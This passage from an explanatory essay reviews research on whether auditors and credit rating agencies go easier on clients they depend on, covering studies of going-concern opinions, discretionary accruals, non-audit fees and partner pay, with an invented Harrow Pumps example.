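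Rothenberg cites three studies that found legal liability to be a stronger incentive than reputation. A fourth, by Karpoff and colleagues (2008), found larger losses from reputation than from legal penalties, but it studied companies caught falsifying their accounts rather than their auditors. The balance also varies between countries. Auditors in Japan face virtually no legal liability, according to Rothenberg, so *L* is close to zero there and nearly all of the incentive has to come from how clients react.

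### A larger client raises both sides of the condition

If Harrow becomes five times as profitable as each of its auditor's 49 other clients, the auditor has 5*Q* to lose by standing firm, where *Q* is the quasi-rent from an ordinary client. With the same 5% chance of exposure, it still expects to lose only 1.2*Q* by giving way.

But the chance of exposure probably rises as Harrow grows. A larger Harrow attracts more analysts and journalists, and its investors have more reason to sue because they lose more if its accounts are wrong. If the chance of exposure doubles to 10%, the auditor expects to lose about 2.5*Q* before any damages. Damages above 25.5*Q*, about five times what it has at stake with Harrow, would then be enough to deter it, compared with 75.5*Q* at a 5% chance of exposure.

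The theory therefore doesn't predict whether auditors are softer on large clients, because that depends on whether exposure and damages grow faster than the quasi-rent as clients get larger. The most worrying client would be one that is large for its auditor but attracts little attention from others, such as a private company with few outside investors.

### Do the other clients want a strict auditor?

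The condition assumes that auditors lose business for being exposed but not for being strict. Simunic and Stein objected that DeAngelo largely ignored why clients would want auditors of different quality. They described another explanation, by Dopuch and Simunic, in which a company hires a credible auditor to reassure investors who suspect its managers are dishonest. Some companies' investors need less reassurance than others. Those companies have less reason to leave after a scandal, so the risk of scandal deters an auditor less if it mainly serves such companies, even if it has hundreds of them.

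If investors value a credible auditor, a company's share price should rise when it hires one. Simunic and Stein report a test by Nichols and Smith (1983) on 51 companies that switched between one of the eight largest accounting firms of the time and a smaller firm. Share prices tended to do better after a switch to a large firm and worse after a switch away, but the difference was not statistically significant.

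More recent evidence suggests that strict auditing can deter clients. Since 2002, US law has required auditors to report significant flaws in a client's internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. According to Quartz's *accounting firms lose work when they hold clients accountable*, Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe examined 13 years of data on 358 US audit firms. An auditor's client growth was on average 2.2% lower for each flaw it reported. Revenue also grew 8% less at auditors that reported flaws than at competitors that didn't.

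A small penalty of this kind can matter a great deal to an auditor with many clients. If standing firm against Harrow also cost the auditor with 50 clients 1% of its other quasi-rents, it would lose 1.49*Q* in total, compared with 1.2*Q* if it gave way. The bond would then weaken the auditor's independence. Cowle and Rowe's figures probably overstate the danger in Harrow's case, because a report on internal controls is public, whereas other companies may never hear about a correction that Harrow made in private. Auditors that report many flaws may also work in places or industries where business was growing slowly anyway.

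*Contagious deregulation* avoids part of that difficulty by studying auditors that lost clients for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. A reform reduced the demand for audits of smaller grants, and the affected auditors lost 1.6 to 1.9 clients on average. They then issued fewer negative audits of the larger grants they still examined. The study attributes this to auditors competing for the remaining clients by offering leniency. The condition suggests they might do this because an auditor with fewer other clients has less to lose from exposure, and because each remaining client is worth more to it if replacements are hard to find.

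### Rating agencies and repeat customers

Credit rating agencies work under a similar arrangement. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the issuer (the company or bank selling the debt) usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to many securities built from pools of often risky home loans. When critics accused them of deliberate leniency, they replied that they would never have risked their reputation.

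Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that defence in a formal model. They found that reputation restrains an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and if its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time. Such an agency may gain little from further honesty, while issuers will pay well for its approval.

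In support, Mathis and colleagues showed that the AAA-rated share of securities backed by risky home loans rose over the preceding eight years, other things being equal. The agencies' growing dependence on this business could explain the rise, but so could an honest belief that house prices would keep going up. Mathis and colleagues recommended a "platform-pays" model, which would change who pays for ratings.

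A rating agency's other income discourages leniency only if a scandal over one product would hurt sales of the rest. deHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, considers such damage plausible because corporate ratings carried the same brands as the failed ratings of mortgage securities and looked identical to them. If investors had treated the two as separate businesses, agencies could have rated mortgage securities leniently without risking their income from corporate ratings.

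Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, adds that a rating agency has two audiences. Investors want accurate ratings, but issuers may prefer generous ones. In a market with few issuers, the same ones return repeatedly, so an agency can build a private reputation among them for leniency while keeping its public reputation for credibility. Frenkel uses this to explain why inflated ratings appeared in mortgage securities, which had few issuers.

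In the condition, a private reputation for leniency adds the value of extra business to *Q*. The auditor with 50 clients would give way if that extra business were worth more than about 0.23*Q*. The issuer notices a generous rating at once, but investors may never learn that it was too generous.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, looked for such favours in actual ratings of securities backed by mortgages and other loans. They controlled for many measures of credit risk and for fixed differences between issuers, so a bank whose securities were always safer than average would not distort the result. Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The favours were larger for very complex deals and deals made during the credit boom.

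Both details fit the condition, because an agency can more easily pass off a generous rating of a complex deal as an honest mistake, and in a boom few borrowers default, so bad ratings take longer to come to light. Causation may also run from ratings to business, because issuers can take more deals to whichever agency rates them generously. That would still give agencies a commercial reason to be generous. In an earlier version of the paper, Efing and Hau argued that favours to the largest clients gave those banks a significant advantage over their competitors and made the market more concentrated. If so, leniency towards large issuers would leave the agencies with even fewer other customers to rely on.

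Rating agencies also sell other services, much as auditors sell consulting. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and $1.2 billion from other services. Since 2010, Indian regulators have required agencies to disclose when they sell other services to the issuers they rate. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes how Baghai and Becker used these disclosures to compare different agencies' ratings of the same debt. Agencies that sold the issuer other services rated its debt 0.3 notches higher (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+). Differences in the debt's quality can't explain the gap, because the debt is the same, but issuers might choose to buy services from agencies that already viewed them favorably.

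Auditors are probably harder to pressure in this way. A bank that sells new securities every few months can use a different rating agency for the next deal, but a listed company has to replace its auditor altogether, which is costly and requires disclosure.

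## Do auditors of listed companies go easier on their large clients?

Theory doesn't settle whether auditors will be softer or stricter with large clients, so researchers have compared how auditors treat clients of different importance. Most studies of listed companies have found no leniency towards important clients, and several have found that auditors are stricter with them. But the best-known study had to estimate importance without fee data, and a later one that used actual fees reached a different result.

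The best-known study is *Does Size Matter?*, by Reynolds and Francis. In September 2000, Francis sent a draft to the SEC, which was considering a rule to stop accounting firms from selling consulting to the companies they audited. He wrote in his cover letter that auditors were "tougher" on an office's larger clients, the opposite of what the SEC feared. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five, which is a reason to look closely at his methods but not to dismiss them.

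### The 1996 tests

Reynolds and Francis started with 6,747 US companies that had Big Five auditors in the 1996 financial year. They used the letterhead on each audit report to identify which of the auditors' 499 offices had issued it. They tested whether offices treated clients differently when those clients were large relative to the office.

One test covered going-concern opinions among the 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow. On average, a company that received the opinion made up 8% of its office's clientele, and one that didn't made up 7%. These averages are close, but the two groups differed in other ways, so Reynolds and Francis fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of a client's importance among companies that are otherwise alike.

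Reynolds and Francis controlled for each company's size, recent losses, any increase in debt, whether it had received a going-concern opinion the year before, and its Z-score, which predicts bankruptcy from ratios such as retained earnings to assets. Management's rescue plans were harder to observe, so they looked in the following year's accounts for large asset sales or new financing and assumed that the auditor had already known about them.

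Clients that made up a larger share of their audit office's clientele were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion. The estimated coefficient was 1.18, the change in the logarithm of the odds when a client's share goes from 0% to 100%. For a company with a 9.2% chance of receiving the opinion, a share 10 percentage points larger would raise that chance to about 10.2%. The effect is small and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. If client importance made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate this far from zero about 6% of the time. By comparison, having received a going-concern opinion the year before multiplied the odds by about 23.

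The other test used discretionary accruals, for which 4,952 companies had enough data. Ignoring sign, these averaged 8.7% of a company's assets. The coefficient on importance was −0.039, so a 10-percentage-point increase in a client's importance went with a drop from 8.7% to about 8.3%. This effect is also small, but chance is a much less plausible explanation (p = 0.0001). The effect appeared both in accruals that raised profit and in those that lowered it, and in both the larger and smaller halves of the companies.

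These figures are from the September 2000 draft. Reynolds and Francis draw the same conclusions in the abstract of the published article. They found no evidence of leniency, and the auditors' concern for their reputation seemed to outweigh their dependence on fees.

The second conclusion is harder to accept than the first. Because Reynolds and Francis held each company's own size constant, a client could score as more important only if its office had fewer or smaller other clients. A scandal at such a client would attract about as much attention, and cost about as much in court, as one at an equally large company audited by a bigger office. The smaller office also has less other business to lose. The condition *Q > p(λR + L)* therefore implies that it should be more lenient, or no different if its partners care about the whole firm's clients, but gives no reason for it to be stricter.

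Better detection might explain it. Offices may put their best people on their biggest clients, or the firm's headquarters may watch an office more closely if it relies heavily on one company. Either would make audits stricter even if the office's partners were no more willing than others to risk a fee.

### A measure that mostly counts clients

Companies did not have to publish their audit fees in 1996, so Reynolds and Francis estimated importance from sales:

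*importance = log(client's sales) ÷ sum of log(sales) for all the office's listed clients*

The draft used logarithms because earlier studies had found that logged sales were closely correlated with audit fees. But logarithms shrink large differences. Suppose an office has two listed clients, one with sales of $10 million and the other $10 billion. Measured in thousands of dollars, as the draft does, their logged sales are 9.2 and 16.1, so the clients score 36% and 64%. If fees rose with the square root of sales, for instance, the larger client would pay 97% of their combined fees. The scores also depend on the unit of currency, and would change to 41% and 59% if sales were measured in single dollars.

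Since most companies have fairly similar logged sales, a client's score depends mainly on how many other clients its office has. Most clients would score between 8% and 12% in an office with 10 typical clients, and between 0.8% and 1.2% in an office with 100. As a result, a company that dominates a large office scores lower than an ordinary company in a small one.

The average score of about 8% doesn't show how dependent offices were either. Each office's client shares add up to 100%, so the average across all clients is the number of offices divided by the number of clients. Here that is 499 ÷ 6,747, or 7.4%, and using actual fees would have given the same average.

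Reynolds and Francis may therefore have found that small offices are stricter, rather than that offices are stricter with important clients. But according to *The effect of big four office size on audit quality*, larger offices should do better audits because they have more experience with listed companies and depend less on each of them. If so, counting clients would have made important clients look more leniently treated than they were, and the result would be stronger than it seems. Small offices also tend to be in smaller cities, though, where companies may have simpler businesses and steadier accruals. The regressions control for some differences between companies, such as size, debt and industry, but probably not all of them.

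Reynolds and Francis checked whether a few unusual offices explained their results by leaving out those with fewer than 3 clients or at least 100, and the results held. This check doesn't separate a client's importance from the number of clients in the remaining offices. They also acknowledge that ignoring private companies overstates the importance of listed ones, especially in small offices, and that a large client may split its fees between several offices. They found no effect on going-concern opinions when they measured importance to the whole firm instead, but even the largest clients are tiny relative to the whole firm, so importance varied little.

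### What happened when researchers had the fees

The SEC adopted its rule in November 2000, and companies began publishing what they paid their auditors early the next year. Lim (2016), in *Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions*, repeated the 1996 tests with actual fees, newer data and an improved model of accruals. Clients that paid more now had larger discretionary accruals, which suggests that the Big Five were more lenient with them. These clients were neither more nor less likely to receive a going-concern opinion. Lim changed the fee measure, the data and the model together, so it isn't clear which change reversed the result on accruals.

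The use of fees alone is unlikely to be the reason, because other researchers also used fees and found no evidence of leniency. For *Client Importance, Non-Audit Fees, and Abnormal Accruals* (2001), Chung and Kallapur collected fees from the statements that companies sent to shareholders between February and June 2001. The published version, *Client Importance, Non-audit Services, and Abnormal Accruals* (2003), covers 1,871 clients of the Big Five. Chung and Kallapur divided each client's fees by the accounting firm's US revenue and, separately, by an estimate of the office's revenue. Neither share had a statistically significant association with discretionary accruals.

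Chung and Kallapur then looked at the companies where they thought leniency was most likely: those with more opportunity or reason to manipulate their earnings, those with weaker boards, and those with less expert auditors. They found no significant association there either. An effect too small for their sample to detect could still exist, but it would have to be small even in these groups.

Australian companies had disclosed their auditors' fees for much longer. Craswell, Stokes and Laughton (2002), in *Auditor independence and fee dependence*, used those disclosures to measure how much accounting firms and their local offices depended on each client. They found that auditors were no less likely to qualify the accounts of clients they depended on, even in situations that put the auditors under more pressure. Qualified opinions are reasonable to study in Australia, but they are very rare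 in the United States because the SEC doesn't accept accounts that have them. However, an Australian auditing standard warned offices against regularly taking more than about 15% of their fees from one client, so the study may have included few cases of extreme dependence.

Insurance companies offer a better way to check the accounts themselves. An insurer has to estimate what it will eventually pay on claims and set aside that amount as a reserve. If it reserves $80 million for claims that end up costing $100 million, it has overstated its profit by $20 million in the meantime. US insurers must report later revisions to these estimates. Eastman (2017) explains in *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors* that comparing the revisions with the first estimate gives a direct measure of managers' bias. Some errors are bad luck, such as an unexpected rise in court awards, but bad luck should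 affect an auditor's important and unimportant clients about equally.

Gaver and Paterson (2007), in *The influence of large clients on office-level auditor oversight*, studied the reserves of 562 insurers in 1993. Insurers in financial trouble tended to reserve too little, but they did so less when they were important to their auditor's local office. This result held for several measures of importance, so it supports Reynolds and Francis's finding better than another study using logged sales would. The study also looks at companies with a strong motive to mislead. But it covers one industry in a single year, and the result could again be explained by offices sending their best people to their largest clients.

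### Stricter after Enron, for about a year

The collapse of Enron in 2001 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 drew much more public attention to auditors. Li (2009), in *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?*, compared going-concern opinions from before and after these events. For each distressed company, Li calculated its share of the local office's fees from listed clients, using audit fees, non-audit fees and the two combined. In 2001, none of these shares was significantly related to the chance of a going-concern opinion. In 2003, companies that made up a larger share of the office's audit fees, or of its total fees, were more likely to receive one.

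Kao, Li and Zhang (2014), in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to...*, extended the data to 2011 and found that the change didn't last, with little association in the years after 2003. They concluded that auditors had reacted temporarily to public scrutiny. One of them, Wenjun Zhang, had already argued in a doctoral thesis, *Three Essays in Audit Quality* (2011), that Li's result was sensitive to the choice of companies and statistical model. Either way, the 2003 result is weak evidence that auditors are normally stricter with important clients, but none of these studies suggests that they are more lenient.

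| Study | Companies | Measure of importance | Sign of audit quality | Treatment of important clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds and Francis | US, 1996: 2,439 distressed; 4,952 in general | Share of the office's logged sales | Going-concern opinions; discretionary accruals | Stricter on both |
| Craswell and colleagues | Australian | Share of the firm's and the office's fees | Qualified opinions | No difference |
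| Chung and Kallapur | 1,871 US clients of the Big Five | Fees as a share of firm revenue and estimated office revenue | Discretionary accruals | No significant difference |
| Gaver and Paterson | 562 insurers, 1993 | Several measures of importance to the office | Reserves for claims | Stricter with weak insurers |
| Li | Distressed US companies, 2001 and 2003 | Share of the office's fees from listed clients | Going-concern opinions | No difference in 2001, stricter in 2003 |
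| Kao and colleagues | US, to 2011 | Fee dependence | Going-concern opinions | Little difference after 2003 |
| Lim | Clients of the Big Five | Actual fees | Discretionary accruals; going-concern opinions | More lenient on accruals, no difference on opinions |

The evidence on going-concern opinions is more consistent than the evidence on accruals. Zhang suggests this is because failing to warn of a bankruptcy is a conspicuous mistake that investors can easily sue over, whereas a generous estimate that an auditor accepts may be within the accounting rules. If auditors do favour important clients, they would probably do it where it is hardest to prove, and Lim's result fits that pattern.

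Most of these studies also look only at the largest accounting firms, which have the most to lose because they have many clients and valuable reputations. Zhang also examined smaller auditors, using 827 yearly observations of their listed clients from 2000 and 2001. The average client provided 22% of its audit office's revenue. Each additional 10 percentage points was associated with accruals that increased reported profits by about a further 0.3% of assets. This result is significant only at the 10% level, so it could easily be chance. Zhang attributes it mainly to the smallest accounting firms, but the estimate for those firms alone was only a third as large and not statistically significant. Zhang found no significant association for the smaller auditors as a whole after Sarbanes-Oxley, or for the largest firms in either period.

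*Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner, Office, and Firm Levels* (Hossain, Coulton and Wang, 2023) also found that individual partners were stricter with the clients that mattered most to them.

### The dispute over non-audit fees

The SEC wanted much more than the publication of fees. Palmrose and Saul (2001), in *The Push for Auditor Independence*, describe how it first tried to separate auditing from most consulting, but settled for narrower restrictions mainly because it could not show that consulting had harmed audits. The SEC replied that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear". Palmrose and Saul had both served on a panel that reviewed a large sample of audits in 2000. The panel identified no audit that consulting had damaged, and judged that consulting had made the audit more effective in about a quarter of the cases where a firm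 supplied both. They both strongly opposed the rule, and Palmrose held a professorship named after PricewaterhouseCoopers.

The new disclosures soon provided evidence for the SEC's side. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) compared companies by the share of their auditor fees that went on non-audit services. *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023), a review of 124 studies, summarises the results. Companies with higher non-audit fees had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to report earnings that met analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign that managers adjusted an estimate to avoid a disappointing figure. They were no more likely to match their previous year's earnings, although managers have a similar reason to do that.

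Within two years, several groups had challenged the finding, mostly using similar data:

- DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no association between non-audit fees and going-concern opinions.
- Ashbaugh and others (2003) also found larger discretionary accruals, but not larger accruals of the kind that increase profit. They found no association with meeting analysts' forecasts.
- Larcker and Richardson (2004) found signs of leniency only when they used non-audit fees as a share of the client's total fees. With other measures of the client's importance to the auditor, higher fees went with better audits.
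- Kinney and others (2004) looked at restatements and separated the types of service. Their results differed from one type to another.

The result from Ashbaugh and others removes much of the reason for concern. If the larger accruals did not raise profit, they must mostly have lowered it. Managers sometimes want that too, but they seldom press auditors to accept it.

Larcker and Richardson's result points to a problem with the ratio, which does not measure how much the auditor depends on the client. Suppose Harrow Pumps pays $2 million for its audit and $500,000 for consulting. Its ratio is 20%, and it provides about 10% of its office's income. A small company pays the same office $100,000 for its audit and $300,000 for tax advice and other work. Its ratio is 75%, but it provides less than 2% of the office's income. By Frankel and colleagues' measure, the small company would be the greater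 threat to independence. Dee and others (2006) had the same problem. They found that a high ratio was associated with accruals that raised profit, but the association did not hold when they measured non-audit fees in other ways.

The ratio can also be high because the audit was cheap. If two companies each buy $1 million of consulting, but the first pays $2 million for its audit and the second pays $1 million, their ratios are 33% and 50%. The cheaper audit may have involved less work. The second company could then have larger accruals because its auditor missed more, even if the consulting had no effect.

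The disclosure categories added to the confusion. Companies had to report fees for the basic audit, for designing financial information systems, and for everything else. As Palmrose and Saul point out, "everything else" included consulting, tax work, and services close to auditing, such as checking the accounts of employee pension plans or of a company the client planned to buy. A company making acquisitions would tend to have high "non-audit" fees. The acquisitions might also cause unusual accruals, and a researcher could mistake the combination for leniency by the auditor.

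Kinney and others avoided much of this problem by analysing each kind of service separately. They found no association between restatements and the two services the SEC had particularly wanted to restrict, which were designing financial information systems and running the client's internal audits (its own checks on its records). Companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditor learned things from the tax work that improved the audit. Companies that bought more unspecified services restated more often.

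### What survived of the original finding

Quick and colleagues conclude that the research as a whole does not clearly show that non-audit services, such as consulting, reduce actual audit quality. They list ten studies of going-concern opinions on US companies, and only one, by Blay and Geiger (2013), associates higher non-audit fees with fewer of these warnings.

The evidence on accruals remains divided. Two studies of US companies published in 2007, one by Hoitash and others and one by Srinidhi and Gul, again associated non-audit fees with lower audit quality, while another that year, by Mitra, found no association. These disagreements are hard to resolve because researchers can choose between several models of accruals, and none is clearly the best.

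A narrower concern about miscellaneous consulting has better support. Paterson and Valencia (2011) also found more restatements among companies that bought "other" services from their auditors, and fewer among those that regularly bought tax services. The consulting need not have caused the errors, since companies with disorganised accounts may buy more advice of every kind. How a service affects the audit may also matter more than its price. Gaver and Paterson, who had found auditors strict with their important insurance clients, reported in 2014 that reserves were less reliable when an insurer's auditor also provided actuarial services, which include estimating the cost of claims. An auditor that helps produce an estimate may be reluctant to criticise it, even if the work earned it little.

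Causholli and others (2014) tested something closer to DeAngelo's theory, in which an auditor gives way to a client to protect income it has not yet earned. They looked at the non-audit services that clients bought later, rather than those they were already buying. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, clients that went on to buy more of these services had lower-quality earnings. The association disappeared after the Act banned many of the services. This is one of the few results that support the SEC's concern and also fit the theory. But the association could have an innocent explanation, such as a reorganisation that both disturbed a company's accruals and left it needing advice.

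Investors have been more suspicious of non-audit fees than most of this research justifies. Quick and colleagues report that such fees usually reduce confidence in the audit, even though their effect on the audit itself is unclear. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that share prices fell when companies disclosed unexpectedly high non-audit fees, but the fall was small and not significant over longer periods. *Audit and non-audit fees and capital market perceptions of auditor independence* (2009) reports no link between the non-audit fee ratio and investors' perceptions of auditor independence from 2001 to 2006. Investors did, however, see auditors as less independent of the clients that mattered most to the auditors' income.

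## Under what conditions does leniency appear?

The condition *Q > p(λR + L)* suggests that leniency is more likely where auditors have less to fear from lawsuits and scandals than the largest firms do when auditing listed clients, or where an auditor that displeases one client would lose more than that client's fee. Researchers have studied both situations.

### Weak courts and regulators

The clearest case of leniency comes from China. Chen, Sun and Wu (2010), in *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*, examined how often individual Chinese auditors issued modified opinions, meaning any report other than a clean one. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to issue a modified opinion to a client that made up more of their business. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes that favoured investors, they were more likely to issue one to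 such a client. An analysis of regulators' sanctions supported both results.

Penalties can explain why auditors became stricter with important clients, rather than treating all clients alike. If nobody punishes a bad audit, the auditor has only the fee to consider, and important clients pay larger fees. Once penalties exist, they are likely to be heaviest for audits of large companies. But comparing two periods in one country can't separate the effects of the reforms from those of other changes, such as China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001.

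Krishnan and Hossain (2017) point out in *Do Audit Partners Succumb to Pressure from Important Clients?* that Chen, Sun and Wu also measured importance by clients' size instead of their fees. Size is an imperfect substitute for fees, since in Belgian data that include both, the correlation between a client's share of its audit partner's fees and its share of the assets the partner audits is only 0.67.

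A low risk of lawsuits doesn't seem to produce leniency on its own. In *Auditor Independence in a Private Firm and Low Litigation Risk Setting*, Hope and Langli (2010) studied Norway, where auditors are rarely sued. They counted 40 court cases against auditors between 1945 and 2005. Only 12 concerned annual accounts and audit reports, and the auditor lost three of those 12. Hope and Langli also chose private companies, whose failures do less damage to an auditor's reputation, and called this combination a "perfect storm" for detecting leniency.

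They used a model of bankruptcy risk to sort the companies into 20 groups and kept groups 13 to 19. They left out the safest companies because these would almost never receive a going-concern opinion. They left out the riskiest because these would soon have no fees to offer, and after a bankruptcy a liquidator would investigate the auditor's work. According to the paper's 2009 draft, this left 42,296 yearly observations from 1997 to 2002, 8% of which had a going-concern opinion. Companies that paid higher fees were no less likely to receive one. The result was the same for fees that were high given the company's size and complexity, for changes in fees from year to year, and for other kinds of modified opinion.

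These tests mostly compare fee sizes, which isn't the same as comparing client importance. The average company paid 45,280 kroner, or about $6,000, and few accounting firms would risk much to keep a client for that amount. Hope and Langli repeated the tests on the tenth of clients that provided the largest shares of their audit firm's income. They wrote that the conclusion was the same but didn't report the estimates.

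Hope and Langli suggest that professional ethics kept the auditors honest. The Norwegian regulator may also have helped, since it supervised about 5,000 auditors and audit firms and withdrew an average of 7.4 licences a year between 1994 and 2005. A Norwegian auditor was therefore much more likely to lose the right to practise than to lose a court case. In the condition, *L* should include that risk as well as damages, so Norway is a weaker test of what happens without penalties than its court records suggest.

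Results from two other countries with few lawsuits are similar. Belgian law caps an auditor's liability for a private company's audit at €3 million. Among 18,638 private Belgian companies from 2008 to 2010, those that mattered more to their audit firm, or to the partner in charge, were no less likely to receive a going-concern opinion. *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence—Evidence from Going Concern Reporting Decisions in Germany* covers manufacturers in financial difficulty between 2005 and 2009 and reports no sign that auditors were less independent of clients that paid high non-audit fees.

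Lam, Mo and Rahman (2024) studied a different obstacle to exposure, a national culture that favours secrecy. Their sample covered companies from 33 countries between 1995 and 2018, and they measured a client's importance by its relative size. In secretive countries, the largest international audit firms were more likely to issue modified opinions to their important clients than to their other clients. The evidence for smaller audit firms was weaker or absent. The result for the largest firms doesn't rule out leniency, because important clients in those countries may have had more problems to report. An auditor could then issue more modified opinions to these clients and still let too many problems pass.

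Private clients may be more of a concern than the Norwegian and Belgian results suggest. Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, used internal assessments of audits, which can detect poor work behind a clean opinion. They found no overall association between non-audit fees and audit quality, but higher non-audit fees were associated with better audits of SEC-registered companies and worse audits of private ones. The result for private companies is what the theory predicts if few outsiders are watching, although a client with high non-audit fees isn't necessarily an important one.

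Some evidence of leniency also comes from Britain, which has strong courts. Krishnan and Hossain cite a study by Ferguson and others (2004) in which clients that mattered more to an audit office had larger discretionary accruals and more restatements.

### Partners and how firms pay them

Even in a country with strong penalties, losing one client can hurt a partner much more than it hurts the firm. Australian partners sign audit reports in their own names, so researchers can add up what each partner's listed clients pay. In one sample of Australian companies from 2003 to 2011, used in *The Effect of Networked Clients' Economic Importance on Audit Quality* (Hossain, Monroe and colleagues, 2016), the average company provided about 40% of its partner's audit fees.

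Australian partners nevertheless seem stricter with the clients they depend on. Hossain, Coulton and Wang studied 2,939 listed companies between 2003 and 2017. The larger a company's share of its partner's audit fees, the more likely it was to receive a going-concern opinion and the smaller its discretionary accruals. They found the same pattern at the office and firm levels when they measured a client's importance by non-audit fees, or by audit and non-audit fees combined.

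Krishnan and Hossain reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 draft, using Australian data for 2003 to 2015. When they included a client's importance to the partner and to the office in the same model, only its importance to the partner was related to going-concern opinions and accruals. The only sign of leniency they found was that, in a small part of the sample, clients that mattered more to their partner were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat an earnings target. Doing so may take only one generous estimate.

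The apparent strictness may arise partly because a struggling company needs more audit work, so its fee tends to rise just as a going-concern opinion becomes more likely. Suppose Harrow Pumps has a bad year and its fee rises from $2 million to $2.5 million, which raises its share of the partner's fees from 40% to about 45%. If the partner then issues a going-concern opinion, a researcher will see an important client treated strictly, even though the partner would have issued the same opinion to any client in that condition. Krishnan and Hossain compared each company with itself in other years, which removes permanent differences between companies but not this problem.

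The number of clients a partner has can also distort these results, just as the number of clients in an office could distort Reynolds and Francis's. After controlling for the partner's number of clients, Hossain, Monroe and colleagues found that important clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion. Without that control, the association was not significant. They suspected that client importance and the number of clients were too closely related for the model to separate their effects. The Australian evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that partners are not generally lenient than for the claim that dependence makes them strict.

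Partner-level results from East Asia are less reassuring. Chi and others (2012) studied Taiwanese companies from 1990 to 2009. Krishnan and Hossain report that the study found partners at smaller accounting firms were more lenient with important clients, but partners at the largest international firms were not. The results were similar for accruals, modified opinions and earnings targets. Krishnan and Hossain also note that legal enforcement is weaker in Taiwan than in Western countries.

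In *Client importance and audit quality*, Chen, Li and Chi came closer to observing the private argument between auditor and client. They used Chinese data on audit adjustments, the unpublished corrections that a company makes to its draft accounts because of the audit. In Harrow's case, the adjustment would be the $6 million taken out of December's sales. The study found that audit quality was lower for clients that mattered more to the partner.

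This contrasts with the strictness that Chen, Sun and Wu found in Chinese auditors' published opinions after 2001. Auditors may be more lenient when the public cannot see their decisions. But important clients may also have better finance departments, which would leave auditors with fewer errors to correct.

How much a partner cares about one client also depends on how the firm shares its profits. An invented firm has 2,000 partners, 10 of them in the office that audits Harrow. Losing Harrow would cost the firm $200,000 a year in profit. A scandal over Harrow's accounts would cost it $20 million a year, of which $1 million would fall on that office. The chance of exposure is 5%.

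| How the firm shares profit | Partner's yearly loss if Harrow leaves | Partner's yearly loss after a scandal | Expected loss from giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among all 2,000 partners | $100 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Equally within each office | $20,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |

A self-interested partner would stand firm under the first arrangement and give way under the second, where the partner loses much more if Harrow leaves and partners elsewhere bear most of the cost of a scandal. Paying partners according to the fees from their own clients would make giving way even more tempting. The example leaves out a partner's fear of losing their job, which would be a reason to stand firm under either arrangement.

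*Going-Concern Opinions* (2000) compared large accounting firms that emphasised local office profits when paying partners with others that emphasised worldwide profits. The basis for pay had no direct effect on whether auditors issued going-concern opinions to struggling clients. But there was some evidence that partners paid from local profits were more sensitive to a client's size when making certain decisions. This evidence is weak because few firms were large enough to compare, and firms differ in many ways besides pay.

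Knechel, Niemi and Zerni (2013) obtained pay data for partners in Sweden and found that those with larger groups of clients, and those who won new clients, earned more. Pay can therefore depend on keeping clients happy, though their result doesn't show that this incentive changes what partners report. Australian partners may face less of this pressure. Jeff Coulton, a researcher on the 2003 to 2017 study, said in UNSW BusinessThink's *Does client 'importance' affect audit partner independence?* that a partner cannot be paid directly for non-audit work the firm does for the partner's audit client.

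### Smaller accounting firms

A small audit firm can depend on one client almost as heavily as a partner does. Krishnan and Hossain note that Equity Funding, an American company at the centre of a famous fraud, provided more than 40% of its auditor's fees. That auditor was at least as dependent as Harrow's partner, for whom the fee far outweighed the risk of losing other clients.

Yet American evidence doesn't show that small firms are generally lenient. Hunt and Lulseged (2007), in *Client importance and non-Big 5 auditors' reporting decisions*, repeated the office-level tests on auditors outside the Big Five and found that they did not allow their larger clients more freedom to manage earnings. Later papers disagree about what the study found on going-concern opinions, but neither version suggests leniency. Krishnan and Hossain report no difference between larger and smaller clients, while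 Hossain, Monroe and colleagues report that important clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion.

Small American firms still face lawsuits and inspections, which may explain why they differ from the small firms in Taiwan. The American firms may also have fewer clients willing to pay for leniency, since investors can put less trust in the accounts of any company with an unknown auditor. Because these studies leave out private clients, some small firms may depend on their listed clients less than they appear to.

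### Income the auditor hopes to win

The fees a client already pays are only part of what the auditor has at stake. Suppose Harrow buys no consulting but is discussing a contract that would bring its auditor 10 a year above cost, starting next year. At 10% interest, the contract is worth 100 today. If the auditor has a 50% chance of winning it, and no chance after a quarrel over the pumps, standing firm puts 50 at risk in addition to the 60 from the audit, and a researcher who looked only at this year's fees would miss the 50.

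Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, argued that contracts under negotiation influence an auditor more than completed ones, particularly if the firm rewards partners for increasing revenue. They found that, before Sarbanes-Oxley, earnings were of lower quality in companies that bought few non-audit services one year and more the next.

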